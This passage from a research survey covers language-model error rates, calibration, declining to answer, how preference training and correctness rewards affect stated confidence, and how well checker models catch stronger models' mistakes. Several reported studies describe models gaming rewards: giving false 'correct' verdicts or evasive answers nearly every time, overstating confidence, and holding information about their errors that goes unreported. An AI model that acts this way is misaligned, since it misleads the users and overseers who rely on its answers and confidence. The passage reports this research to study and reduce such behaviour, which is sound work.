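If the model is wrong every time, the error is all bias. If it is wrong one time in ten, the error of 0.1 consists of 0.01 bias and 0.09 variance. Hägele and colleagues add up variance and error over a set of questions and call the ratio *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and it approaches 1 if the mistakes are scattered over questions that the model usually gets right. (Their main results use a version based on the log score, but the Brier version gave similar ones.)

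They collected at least 30 answers per question. For the multiple-choice tests, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance they measured includes sensitivity to wording as well as random sampling.

To study the effect of size, Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They sorted the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. As models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions but somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe this last trend as noisy.

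The difference comes from variance, which fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones as the models grew, while bias fell at a similar rate on both. Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 models didn't become more incoherent on the hardest questions.

The length of reasoning had a stronger effect than model size. Frontier models' errors were more incoherent on tasks that took more reasoning or actions, both for science questions and for programming tasks. On the same question, attempts longer than the median had more incoherent errors than shorter attempts, although they were about equally accurate.

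### Which errors can resampling catch?

Resampling can reduce variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o4-mini by averaging its probabilities over up to 32 attempts at difficult science questions. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, and bias stayed the same.

Resampling a model and taking a majority vote can make some errors more consistent. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, a vote over 15 attempts is right 79% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right only 21% of the time. The votes may still be close, so a checker should record the count as well as the winning answer.

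Errors can be hard to rank even when variance is high. If a model has a 40% chance of error on every question, its error-incoherence is 0.6, but the amount of disagreement will be similar on every question, so a reviewer can't use it to decide which questions to check first. Voting would still remove many of the errors, but it may be impossible when an agent acts on the world, because nobody can undo an action and try it again.

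Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors persist as models grow, while Hägele and colleagues found that some errors become less repeatable. These results mostly don't conflict. Tan and colleagues tested short factual questions, which resemble the easier questions in Hägele and colleagues' study. On those easier questions, larger models' errors also became more consistent. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent on questions that needed long reasoning, which Tan and colleagues didn't test.

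The two papers also measure different things. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 14 of 15 samples, Tan and colleagues call the error inconsistent, but about 93% of it counts as bias in the bias–variance split. Incoherence can also rise while the number of self-consistent errors stays constant, if the model's other errors are variable enough.

Together, the papers suggest that repeated sampling will keep more of its value on long reasoning problems than on factual recall. The evidence on factual recall is stronger because it covers two model families and shows a clear drop in inconsistent errors, while the trend on the hardest questions is noisy.

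### Declining to answer

A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from a company that evaluates AI models, measures this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. It reports accuracy over all questions and a hallucination rate, which is

$$h = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model didn't get right on which it gave an answer instead of declining. This makes it roughly the opposite of a catch rate. It differs from the error rate of the answers a user sees because its denominator leaves out the model's right answers.

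Like any catch rate, the hallucination rate can mislead on its own, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate on an earlier version of the leaderboard was 1%, from a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. The test also has a net score, which adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and counts the rest as zero.

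On this test, larger models are more reliably better at answering correctly than at declining questions they would get wrong. When the test launched in November 2025, larger open models tended to answer more questions correctly, but Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%.

A model's accuracy can improve while its hallucination rate gets worse. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%).

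| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 654 | 672 |
| Wrong | 220 | 238 |
| Declined or partly right | 126 | 90 |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 25% | 26% |

Fable 5.1 gave 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones, so its net score didn't change. The hallucination rate rose by nine points, but the error rate among attempted answers rose by only one. For someone who checks these answers, the newer model is slightly worse: it knows more, but it gives less warning when it doesn't know. (The tests used a safety feature that passes some questions to another Claude model, so the scores don't belong entirely to Fable.)

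By contrast, the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). A newer and more accurate model can therefore become either better or worse at declining to answer.

In October 2026, the company replaced the question set with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the new version and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest.

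More detailed figures are available for slightly older models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. It gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54. The missing numbers follow from the definitions, because the net score is accuracy $a$ minus the share of questions answered wrongly, which is $h(1-a)$. With the net score written as a fraction $n$,

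$$a = \frac{n + h}{1 + h}.$$

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | about 59% | 11% | about 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | about 62% | 51% | about 24% |

The GPT figures are the roughest, because they combine a hallucination rate from the model's highest effort setting with a net score from a slightly lower setting.

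Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right than Fable 5.1, but a user can trust its answers much more. It gives a wrong answer to only about 5 questions in 100, compared with 22 for Fable 5.1. However, it leaves about 37 in 100 without a full answer, and it might have got some of those right by guessing. It was confident enough to give the wrong answers that remain, so its confidence may be of little help in finding them.

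### More accurate but worse calibrated

An August 2026 experiment shows that the old worry that large networks are overconfident can apply to recent language models too. Lin and colleagues gave two models 300 questions that require combining facts from several articles. Each model had up to six steps to look up articles, and at every step it stated the probability that its final answer would be right.

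Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 71.7% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-32B, a much older open model, succeeded on 65.7%. But Gemini's calibration error was about twice as large, at 0.248 compared with 0.125. Gemini was overconfident at every step, and more so at later steps.

Part of Qwen's advantage comes from errors that cancel out. At the first step it was underconfident, with an average stated probability of 49% and a success rate of 66%. By the sixth step it was overconfident, with an average stated probability of 45% and a success rate of 13%. Measuring each step separately and averaging the results raises Qwen's calibration error from 0.125 to 0.196, much closer to Gemini's overall figure.

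Gemini's calibration was worse, but its errors were not necessarily harder to find. Its stated probabilities ranked successes above failures significantly better than the step number did. Qwen's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.59, and their advantage over the step number was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Recalibration could reduce Gemini's overconfidence without changing its ranking.

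Lin and colleagues found a worse problem in a small model. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B carry out simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps and forecast their own success. Qwen completed 51% of the tasks, and its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.53. Llama completed 32%, and its AUROC was 0.29, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. The less accurate model therefore made more errors, but it tended to be more confident when it would fail than when it would succeed. It was most overconfident late in a run, when most of the tasks still unfinished were ones it would fail. Recalibration that preserves the order of the forecasts can't fix this ranking.

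## What training with human feedback and correctness rewards does to confidence

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compares the probability the model gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The two matched well before reinforcement learning but not afterwards. Later papers often cite the report's two plots of this result, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints both.

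The plots concern calibration only, so they leave open whether the trained model's errors had become harder to find.

### Why text prediction produces calibrated confidence

A base model's calibration is a little surprising, since nobody trains it to judge its own answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They measure confidence by how much 50 sampled answers to the same question agree in meaning.

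Developers train base models to minimise the log score on text. Suppose that on some large set of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer, counting every wording of it, but the favourite is right only 60% of the time. The model could then improve its score with a simple adjustment. It would multiply the probability of every wording of the favourite by 6/7 and the probability of everything else by 4/3, which brings the totals to 60% and 40%. The part of the penalty that depends on this choice falls from

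$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696 \quad\text{to}\quad -0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673.$$

The saving of 0.023 is the reliability term of the log score. Training that keeps lowering the penalty should therefore remove miscalibration of this kind. The full argument has three steps, and they are not equally secure:

1. A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this.
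2. Training finds any adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. This is an assumption, with proofs of weaker versions.
3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes its first word, how its answers will be distributed. The model needs to know what it is likely to answer, but not whether that answer is right. The proof here shows only that such a model could represent the adjustment simply.

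Preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) don't minimise the log score on text, so they don't push a model towards calibration. In theory, nothing in either method maintains calibration, though they won't necessarily ruin it.

The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect a model to be calibrated on questions about common misconceptions, where much of what people write is wrong. The adjustment depends only on the confidence level, so it affects reliability but not resolution.

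### Tests on base models and their trained versions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a full sentence. Neither size nor accuracy made a clear difference to calibration. The early result that larger models are better calibrated came from multiple-choice questions, where confidence is the probability of a single token, and it doesn't seem to carry over to confidence measured by sampling.

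Many of the models with further training were overconfident. The cleanest comparison uses three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral:

- the base model;
- a version that developers had fine-tuned on example conversations, which is still text prediction and still uses the log score;
- a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

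As the theory predicts, the preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This result narrows down the cause more than the GPT-4 plots do because it separates the effect of preference training from that of fine-tuning, but it comes from only one family of models.

The theory might also explain why some researchers have found image classifiers badly overconfident while others have found them well calibrated. Developers of language models usually stop training before the log score on unseen data starts to rise, but developers of image classifiers care more about accuracy and often train past that point.

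Step-by-step reasoning disrupts calibration even in base models. A model usually can't predict its final answer to a mathematics problem before working through it, so the third step of the argument fails. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter over different wrong ones, the confidence is 0.6, but the most common answer is almost always right on questions like this. Recalibration could correct this underconfidence. Models with further training were underconfident on school mathematics when they reasoned, and overconfident on harder problems.

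To test the explanation more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict a base model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easy to predict were better calibrated.

Reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compares the answers a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model gives immediately with those it gives after reasoning. Reasoning concentrated the probability on the leading answer for 67% of questions. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in only 4% of cases, and in 72% the model settled on the same wrong answer.

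Some of the overconfidence may come from the chat format rather than from training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so nobody could separate the two causes. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer supplied by a user. A reviewer might therefore get a more useful confidence figure by pasting the answer into a new question.

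### Rewards for confident wording

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng and colleagues found that reward models, which predict people's preferences in RLHF, give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of how good the responses are. They also found that models overstate their confidence more after RLHF than before.

A small bias of this kind can do a lot of damage. Say the reward for an answer is its quality plus a bonus of $kq$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $k$ is a small positive number. The best policy is to state $q = 1$ every time, however small $k$ is, because the reward contains nothing that favours a lower figure on a wrong answer. Real reward models are less simple, so the pull towards certainty should be weaker than this. (Confident wording can also mislead the people who judge the answers, which is a separate problem.)

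Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies. One trains the reward model on examples that include explicit confidence scores, and the other adjusts each reward using the language model's stated confidence and a running average of past rewards.

How much RLHF harms calibration depends on how confidence is measured. Katherine Tian and co-authors reported in 2023 that the confidence RLHF models state in words is better calibrated than their token probabilities. Those probabilities may still help rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. Benjamin Plaut, Khanh Nguyen and Tu Trinh found in a 2025 paper that chat models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions "are miscalibrated but still predict correctness". If that holds generally, recalibration can correct much of the miscalibration in the GPT-4 plots.

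### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no human raters to impress, but its reward favors guessing over admitting uncertainty. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. "I don't know" also earns 0, because it doesn't match the solution. If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ on average, which beats declining whenever $p$ is above zero. The reward also doesn't depend on how confident the model says it is.

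Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks create the same incentive for developers. They examined ten popular ones and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gives partial credit. On those nine, a model that always guesses will therefore beat an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example from DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. When asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to answer only if it knew, the model gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. Anyone who saw all three answers would know not to trust them, but a user who asked once would see only a specific date.

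Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and to grade accordingly. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. Answering then pays on average

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above $t$. The penalty is 1 for $t = 0.5$, 3 for $t = 0.75$ and 9 for $t = 0.9$. (The paper gives 2 for the middle case, which seems to be a slip.) A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer when $t$ is 0.5, for an average gain of 0.2, and decline when $t$ is 0.9, where answering would cost 3 points on average. The net score in Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, which takes off a point for each wrong answer, corresponds to $t = 0.5$.

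Stating the threshold in the instructions is important because people disagree about how bad an error is. Without it, a cautious model and a bold one can each be best under some unstated penalty, but with it, one model can in principle do best at every threshold.

A reward can also favour the wrong verdict when only one of the possible verdicts can be tested. In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a model judges whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it has to supply an input on which the program fails, and running the program can confirm that. No test can confirm "correct". The model receives a reward of $r$ for a working counterexample and $b$ for answering "correct", whether or not the answer is true. If the program is buggy and the model finds a working counterexample with probability $p$, its expected reward is $pr$ for trying to find one and $b$ for answering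 "correct". With $p = 0.7$, $r = 1$ and $b = 0.8$, the false answer has the higher expected reward, 0.8 compared with 0.7.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained small models on tasks of this kind, including logic puzzles and an arithmetic task with "I don't know" as the safe option. Most runs with $pr$ well below $b$ ended with the model giving the false or evasive answer nearly every time, but no run with $pr$ above $b$ did. When $pr$ was just below $b$, some models got better at finding valid evidence quickly enough to recover. A larger reward for finding bugs isn't always better, though. When $pr$ was three times $b$, two programming models had a high catch rate but also called about half of the correct programs buggy.

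### What RLVR did to one model's confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of RLVR on the base model Qwen2.5-7B. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so a model could sometimes detect from the text that evidence was missing. They also trained another version with a reward that includes a Brier term.

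| | Before training | RLVR | Reward with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Brier score | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

RLVR improved accuracy by 23 points and the Brier score by 0.16, so by either measure the model got much better. But the figures after RLVR are what one would get from a model that states a confidence of 1 for every answer. Such a model has one confidence level, at which 63% of answers are right, so

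$$\underbrace{(1-0.63)^2}_{\text{reliability } 0.137} - \underbrace{0}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{0.63 \times 0.37}_{\text{uncertainty } 0.233} = 0.37.$$

The calibration error would also be 0.37, and the AUROC would be 0.5. All three match the table. For a model that always reports full confidence, the Brier score equals the error rate, so the score can improve greatly while the confidence remains useless for finding errors.

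RLVR can't have done much damage here, though, because the base model's stated confidence was already poor. Its calibration error implies an average confidence of about 0.93 (assuming it was overconfident throughout), and its AUROC of 0.54 was barely above chance. Damani and colleagues also asked the RLVR model for its confidence only during testing, not during training.

The harm is easier to see on six other sets of questions, where training on HotpotQA hardly changed accuracy (53.3% before and 53.9% after). The Brier score worsened from 0.41 to 0.46, and the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The scores after training again match those of a model that is certain of every answer.

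### Adding a Brier term to the reward

The alternative reward subtracts the Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. With $Y = 1$ for a right answer, $Y = 0$ for a wrong one and $q$ for the stated confidence, it is

$$Y - (q-Y)^2.$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected Brier penalty is $(p-q)^2 + p(1-p)$, as in the derivation of the Brier score's properness. The expected reward is therefore

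$$p - (p-q)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

For any given answer, the best confidence $q$ to state is $p$, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. In theory, a model can therefore state its confidence honestly without becoming less accurate.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would get a perfect score. If the log score replaced the Brier penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate mistake with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. An honest answer would earn more than the deliberate mistake only if its chance of being right exceeded about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that other bounded proper scores work too, if the reward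 for correctness has enough weight.

This reward is closely related to the threshold scheme of Kalai and colleagues. Rescale that scheme so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs $t$, which leaves the best choice at each threshold unchanged. Both cases are then $Y - t$. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence $q$ is above $t$, and average the result over every threshold from 0 to 1:

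$$\int_0^q (Y-t)\,dt = qY - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[Y - (q-Y)^2\right].$$

Damani and colleagues use this as half of their reward. A single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below it, but rewarding a model across all thresholds is the same as rewarding it for stating the right confidence level.

In the experiment, the new reward kept accuracy within a point of RLVR, lowered calibration error to 0.03, and raised AUROC to 0.69. Much of the improvement in Brier score came from better calibration, which methods that need less compute could also have provided. Recalibrating the RLVR model to state 0.63 every time would improve its score from 0.37 to 0.233. The remaining improvement, to 0.21, comes from resolution, which recalibration can't add. The new model's relative resolution is only about 0.1, which means its confidence accounts for roughly a tenth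 of the variation in its correctness.

Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the prompt. When Damani and colleagues asked the RLVR model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without that extra reasoning. On the six other sets of questions, this model's AUROC was still 0.68, but its calibration error was 0.21, so someone who set a review threshold on familiar questions would need to reset it for new ones.

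Models also have trouble learning from a calibration reward to state confidence values they rarely use. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that, before this training, three models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a response only if the model sometimes produces it. The push towards stating a value more often is $\pi(u - J)$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the model states it, $u$ is its average reward and $J$ is the average reward over all values.

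Suppose a model's answers have a 30% chance of being right, and it gives its confidence as either 0.95 or 0.3. If it gives 0.3 half the time, training's push towards 0.3 is about 0.106. If it gives 0.3 only 1% of the time, the push is about 0.004, or 25 times weaker, even though 0.3 is the correct confidence.

Wang and colleagues therefore trained a model on a wide range of confidence values before starting reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of answers that were right and either 1, if that answer was right, or 0, if it was wrong. For a question the model solves 40% of the time, the target is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. This preparation raised the AUROC achieved with Damani and colleagues' reward on mathematics from 0.82 to 0.86 and lowered the calibration error from 0.14 to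 0.09.

The preparatory step alone was less useful outside mathematics. On general questions, it cut calibration error from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. A developer looking only at calibration would have counted this as a success, even though errors would have been harder for a reviewer to pick out.

### Studies in which RLVR left ranking alone

Ordinary RLVR doesn't always make a model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for correctness only. Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 59% to 64%, and the AUROC of its stated confidence went from 0.72 to 0.73. On general questions, the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.64. The calibration error on mathematics was above 0.3 both before and after, so the model was already overconfident before this training and remained so.

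Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, measured confidence by repeated sampling instead of asking for a number. They trained three models on HotpotQA and averaged the results over four sets of questions:

| Model family | AUROC before RLVR | AUROC after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| Qwen | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| Mistral | 0.743 | 0.748 |

For Llama on HotpotQA itself, accuracy rose from 19% to 31% and AUROC from 0.71 to 0.81, so the model's errors became easier to detect as it became more accurate.

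A correctness reward doesn't guarantee this. It is zero for every wrong answer, whether the model gives the same one each time or a different one, so training may leave a model repeating a single mistake. Yu and colleagues added a reward for right answers that agree with the model's other attempts and for wrong answers that disagree with them. This raised the average AUROCs to between 0.80 and 0.87. It is one of the few methods aimed directly at errors that a model repeats, though it lowered Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA (27%, compared with 31% for RLVR).

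The results for stated confidence are more mixed. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained models on mathematics and compared several sources of confidence on the same answers. The separate estimator is an external model trained to predict whether an answer is right. The table gives AUROCs.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Qwen3-8B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, other | Qwen3-8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before RLVR | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
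| Stated, after RLVR | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Token probability, after | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Separate estimator, after | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

In a third model, a version of Llama, the AUROC of stated confidence on mathematics fell from 0.61 to 0.51. So RLVR made stated confidence worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones in two models and better in one, and in that model it became worse on other subjects.

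Wang and colleagues also started from Qwen3-8B, but they measured an AUROC of 0.72 before RLVR on mathematics, while Lee and Lee measured 0.51. The two teams used different prompts and problem sets. The gap between their measurements is larger than most of the effects that researchers attribute to RLVR, so no single before-and-after comparison deserves much weight.

### Whether the information is destroyed or unreported

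If RLVR destroyed a model's information about its own errors, no method should be able to recover it from the trained model. If the information is still there but the stated confidence doesn't reflect it, some other readout should be better than stated confidence at ranking the same answers by how likely they are to be correct.

Damani and colleagues tried several ways of measuring confidence in their RLVR models. One was a separate classifier, which was another full-sized copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they trained to predict whether an answer was correct.

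| AUROC after RLVR | HotpotQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.78 |

On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of a model that always claimed certainty ranked its answers slightly better than the stated confidence of the model trained with the Brier reward (0.72 against 0.69), so the model still had information about which of its answers were likely to be correct. The token probabilities were badly overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.36, but recalibration could correct that. On mathematics they were nearly useless, perhaps because the model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, before it writes the final one. The probe did better there.

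The separate classifier is weaker evidence that the trained model held information about its own errors. The classifier is a second model, so its success shows only that the errors can be detected from the first model's text.

In a stricter test on one of their logic tasks, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to predict the true verdict from a model's activations. They then trained the model with a reward that led it to give the false verdict nearly every time. The probe could still predict the true verdict without being refitted, so the model must still have represented the truth in much the same way, even though its answers no longer reflected it.

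In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of RLVR on school mathematics. At each stage, they planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions and trained probes to detect them. The probes' AUROC for one kind of mistake stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, a variation within the margin of error, and was just as stable for two other kinds. But the model's accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to measure the probes against. The mistakes were also planted, and models tend to recognise their own mistakes less easily than those of others.

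Even without RLVR, models' outputs don't convey all of this information. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics before any extra training. A probe had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.75 for the best other signal, token probability. After the researchers trained the model with a calibration reward, the probe still scored higher, 0.93 to 0.87. For GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model that makes forecasts, the probe scored 0.78 and the stated confidence 0.69. For the same paper's RLVR-trained forecaster, however, the probe was better calibrated than the stated confidence but ranked answers no better.

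Some of the most impressive figures for internal readouts are for predicting something other than correctness. Kumaran and colleagues report a probe with an AUROC of 0.986 on Gemma 3 27B, but it predicts whether the model will endorse its answer when asked, and a model can consistently endorse a wrong answer. The same activations predicted which of the model's revised answers would be right with an AUROC of only 0.61, although nothing the model openly said or did predicted this better than chance.

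The evidence therefore favours the view that the information remains in the model but goes unreported, at least on the kind of material the model trained on. The evidence is much weaker for other material. In Lee and Lee's results on subjects other than mathematics, no readout of Qwen3-8B after RLVR scored above 0.57, while its stated confidence had scored 0.65 before RLVR. Perhaps the training did remove some information, or perhaps an estimator trained on mathematics doesn't transfer to other subjects. Training a probe on those subjects could show which explanation is right.

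Even where the information survives, someone who sees only the model's text can't use its activations or token probabilities to find it.

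## Whether other models and people can spot a stronger model's errors

Someone who sees only a model's text can still check it by reading it closely or giving it to another model. Both methods depend on the checker noticing mistakes, and a stronger model's mistakes, though fewer, may each be harder to notice.

### Catch rates by strength of the answering model

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models both as answerers and as checkers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and covered mathematics (2,347 problems), general knowledge (1,196) and reasoning in ordinary language (901).

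Every model attempted every problem 64 times. For each model and problem, the researchers then picked eight attempts, four right and four wrong where possible. A checker read the problem and one attempt, wrote out its reasoning, and judged whether the attempt was correct without seeing the official answer.

Strong models tend to fail on harder problems, so a difference in catch rates between models could be due to the problems rather than the models. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated catch rates only on problems that every model got wrong at least once.

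In mathematics, a Qwen2.5-72B checker caught 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Catch rates also fell as the answering model got stronger in the other two subjects, and for nearly all the checkers. The trend held when the researchers added a 235-billion-parameter model and when they changed the instructions to the checker.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the kind of mistakes stronger models make. A weak model's wrong solution often contains a surface error, such as an arithmetic slip or two statements that contradict each other. A strong model may overlook a case near the start and then reason consistently from there, so the solution is wrong but reads well. When the researchers had another model check wrong solutions for surface errors, it found them less often in stronger models' solutions. This is what we would expect if the most noticeable errors disappear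 first as models improve.

The drop from 68% to 17% may not be purely an effect of the answerer's strength. One reason is that the checker and the stronger answerer both come from the Qwen series, and models tend to be lenient towards work that resembles their own. Other checkers show a similar trend, which suggests that this leniency is not the whole explanation, but it may exaggerate the drop for this pair.

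The checkers also accepted more of the correct answers when the answerer was strong, so they may have become more willing to accept polished work. Suppose a checker starts with a catch rate of 68% and a false-alarm rate of 30% (a made-up figure). In the signal detection model from earlier, becoming more lenient could lower those rates to 17% and about 3%, with no loss in the checker's ability to tell right from wrong. A stricter cut-off would then recover many of the missed errors but also cause more false alarms. The experiment is therefore better evidence that catch rates fall than that the errors have become impossible to separate from correct answers.

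### How far the error rate has to fall

A stronger model can still be the safer choice if its errors are rare enough. Let $e$ be the error rate and $d$ the catch rate. The share of all answers that are wrong and get past the checker is $e(1-d)$. This share is smaller for the new model only if

$$\frac{e_{\text{old}}}{e_{\text{new}}} > \frac{1-d_{\text{new}}}{1-d_{\text{old}}}.$$

With catch rates of 0.68 and 0.17, the checker's miss rate rises from 0.32 to 0.83, which is 2.6 times as high. The error rate must therefore fall by more than a factor of 2.6 before fewer errors slip through. Here is what that means for an old model with an error rate of 40%:

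| | Errors in 1,000 answers | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 400 | 272 | 128 |
| New model, 20% wrong | 200 | 34 | 166 |
| New model, 15.4% wrong | 154 | 26 | 128 |
| New model, 10% wrong | 100 | 17 | 83 |

The new model in the second row makes half as many errors as the old one, yet 38 more of them get through.

Someone who discards flagged answers may care more about the share of errors among the remaining answers. This rule is a little easier to satisfy, because a better model also leaves more correct answers. If the checker accepts every correct answer, the old model leaves 728 answers, of which 17.6% are wrong. The new model with 200 errors leaves 966, of which 17.2% are wrong, so it roughly breaks even. In general, the model's ratio of wrong to right answers has to fall by a factor of 2.6. The two rules give nearly the same result when errors are rare.

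In Zhou and colleagues' own tests of this kind, checking narrowed the stronger model's lead but usually did not eliminate it. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. The lead fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o checked both models' answers and the researchers dropped the ones it rejected. Across whole subjects, checking closed 30 to 50% of the gap for most pairs of models.

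The rule also needs catch rates that reflect how people will use the model. Zhou and colleagues measured theirs on shared problems, with wrong answers making up about half of the sample where possible. In ordinary use, the stronger model's errors will come from different and probably harder problems, so a company would have to measure the catch rate on those.

### When a better checker helps

The obvious response is to upgrade the checker along with the model. Zhou and colleagues found that models that solve more problems are generally better at checking answers to them. They measured checking by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of correct answers accepted, so guessing scores 0.5.

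The benefit depended on how hard the problem was, which they judged by the share of all the models' attempts that succeeded:

- On middling problems, where 40 to 50% of attempts succeeded, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the checker's own ability.
- On hard problems, where 10 to 30% succeeded, it levelled off at about 0.65 in mathematics and hardly rose at all in the other subjects.
- On easy problems, where 80 to 90% succeeded, it rose gradually until the checker itself could solve about 90% of them, then steeply.

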